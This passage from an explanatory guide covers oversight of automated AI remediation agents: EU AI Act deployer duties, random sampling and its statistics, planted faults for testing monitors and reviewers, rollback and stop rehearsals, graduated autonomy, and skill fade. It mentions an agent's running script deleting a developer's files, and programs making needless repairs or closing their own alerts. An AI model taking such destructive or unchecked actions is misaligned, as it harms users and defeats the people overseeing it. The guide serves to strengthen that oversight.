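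The employer may also have legal duties after the repair. Under Article 26, a deployer with reason to think that the system presents a risk, as the Act defines it, must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must report a serious incident immediately. If the program closes its own alert once the data look right, there may be no one checking whether either duty applies. The owner's rule should therefore send cases that might trigger these duties to a person, even when the repair has worked.

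Article 26 also requires deployers of many high-risk systems to tell people that a system is making or helping to make decisions about them. That helps an applicant ask questions, but none of the three articles sets up a procedure for contesting an automatic repair. Article 12 also doesn't list the details that a log of repairs should contain. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that records of inputs, tool calls and errors are not enough where people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation or repair. This argument goes further than the wording of Article 12, but recording who owned the rule takes almost no effort.

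None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product legislation in Annex I. A system already in use on the relevant date generally comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. There is no enforcement practice yet, so a company that relies on automatic repair in a high-risk system should get legal advice.

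### What 300 clean cases can show

A review of escalated cases can't find the faults that the monitor missed, so somebody also has to check a random sample of the cases that never reached a person. The sample should include actions that raised no alarm and repairs that the program recorded as successful. The checker should use evidence that the monitor didn't, such as a bank statement when checking an invoice.

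Suppose that the checker examines 300 randomly chosen cases and finds nothing wrong. If the true share of faulty cases were p, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

At p = 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A rate much above 1% would make a clean sample less likely still, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. It can't say that the rate is zero. If the agent takes 100,000 actions a month, 1% would be 1,000 faulty actions. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean cases:

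| Cases checked without finding a fault | Highest fault rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | About 6% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

These figures hold only if the checker notices every fault. If the checker catches only half of them, the true fault rate could be as high as about 2% even after 300 clean cases. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, it could be as high as about 7%. Checking 300 cases carefully may therefore be better than rushing through 1,000.

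A company should also sample each class of action separately. If the 300 cases cover ten classes equally, each class has only 30, and finding no faults in those 30 is still consistent with a fault rate of nearly 10% in that class. Where an action is rare and its effects are serious, the company should probably check every case.

### Plant faults and rehearse repairs

Planting faults shows how much the monitor and the reviewers miss. A tester might insert an invoice with an unapproved notification into a copy of the accounts system, or into a small part of the live one where it can't cause a real payment. The tester knows the correct response in advance, so they can check each step from the alarm to the repair and its record. Some planted cases should only look like faults, to reveal needless repairs too.

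AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design that mixes such cases into a small share of an agent's ordinary traffic. It checks whether the agent called the expected tools in the right order and avoided forbidden ones, and it keeps the results out of the figures for real work. This is a sensible way to notice that an agent has changed. But the test should also compare effects, because a correct sequence of calls can still have a wrong effect, as hidden database triggers show. AWS reports no results for the design.

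Human reviewers should be tested with planted cases too. They should know that some requests are tests but not which ones, and the tester has to block any dangerous effect whatever they answer. A reviewer who catches only 86% of planted faults would still catch all of 20 about one time in 20, so a perfect score on 20 faults is limited evidence that a reviewer rarely misses one. Planted faults also include only problems their designers thought of, so they can't replace the random sample.

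A rollback rehearsal should include conditions that make real rollbacks fail, such as edits made after the snapshot, a missing backup or the permissions available at night. The restoration has to preserve the later edits and finish within the time the rule assumes. The company should repeat the rehearsal after any change to the database, permissions or backup provider.

The stop control needs its own rehearsal. In AWS's design, an emergency stop makes the gateway between the agent and its tools block every call, typically within seconds. That would prevent an agent from starting another deletion, but it might not have helped the developer whose files disappeared in 103 seconds, because the script was already running and blocking new calls doesn't end a running process. A test with a long, harmless script would reveal this gap.

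The company should also track each reviewer's workload alongside their results on planted faults. AWS suggests adjusting the review threshold if these figures suggest fatigue, but the owner should first check a random sample of the actions people would no longer review to confirm that they are safe.

### Withdraw permission from one class at a time

The owner should decide before the rule starts which failures will end its permission to repair, because after a failure people will be under pressure to call it an exception. A single event should end that permission if the program repairs something outside its limits, leaves no record or destroys data that nobody can restore. A failed rollback rehearsal should also suspend every repair that depends on that rollback.

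For less serious mistakes, the owner should suspend the program only after a set number of them. For example, if the owner accepts a program that makes a needless repair 2% of the time, suspending it after three needless repairs in a batch of 50 would wrongly suspend it in about 8% of batches. If its error rate rose to 10%, the same limit would suspend it in about 89% of batches. A limit of one would react faster but would suspend the acceptable program in about 64% of batches, and people would soon start to ignore the rule.

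AWS's design similarly promotes an agent slowly and demotes it immediately. A new agent may only read data. It gains permissions as its score rises, and loses them as soon as its safety measure falls below a fixed floor, however good its other results are. But the score covers only the last 50 actions, and 50 clean actions are still consistent with a fault rate of about 6%. That is weak evidence for giving an agent AWS's highest level of permissions, where it has full access and people check its work only afterwards.

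The safety measure also depends partly on reviewers. If operators reject 30% of an agent's proposals, the measure can't exceed 70 out of 100. Only rejections are useful evidence, because with the 97% approval rate of Claude Code users, the limit would be 97 whether or not anyone had read the requests.

A remediation program should lose permission only for the class of action that failed. GitHub, for example, stopped its database program from moving primaries between regions but let it keep moving them within a region. The program can usually keep containing faults while people take over the repairs, provided the team can handle the work. If the program was making 40 repairs a day, people would need ten hours to do them at 15 minutes each. If that is too much, the owner should slow the agent down until the team can keep up. The program should get that permission back only after somebody has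 found the cause of the failure and the corrected version has passed new tests.

### People who see only the rare failures

Automating routine repairs leaves people with the hardest ones and less practice at them. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes this problem in industrial plants. Designers leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, and the operators' skills fade through lack of use. An operator who used to run the plant by hand may still cope, but a successor who has only ever watched the machine may not.

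Suppose five engineers used to restore data 100 times a year, or 20 times each. A program takes over the 95 simple cases. Each engineer now does about one restoration a year, probably one the program couldn't handle. The company may not notice the loss of skill for years, because its most experienced engineers still remember the old procedure. Sampling won't reveal it either if the samples contain only cases that the program repaired.

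Bainbridge's remedies included letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that wasn't possible. An engineering team could reserve some real repairs for people, but it should choose faults that do little harm while they last. In the example of failing shop pages, waiting for a person would add $2,800 in harm each time, so a copy of the service is a better place to practise. The rollback rehearsals can provide this practice if engineers sometimes run them without the program's help and take turns leading.

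Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't foreseen, so operators need general strategies for finding out what is wrong as well as practice on a fixed list of faults. A useful exercise would give an engineer a database that the repair program has already changed twice, along with one misleading success message, and ask what to stop first and what evidence to collect. This is close to a real escalation after automatic repair has failed.

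Bainbridge also observed that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the largest investment in training. A company that automated repairs to save its engineers' time should therefore include the time they spend practicing when it compares automatic repair with human repair. An owner who can't get that time for the team should reduce what the program is allowed to do alone.
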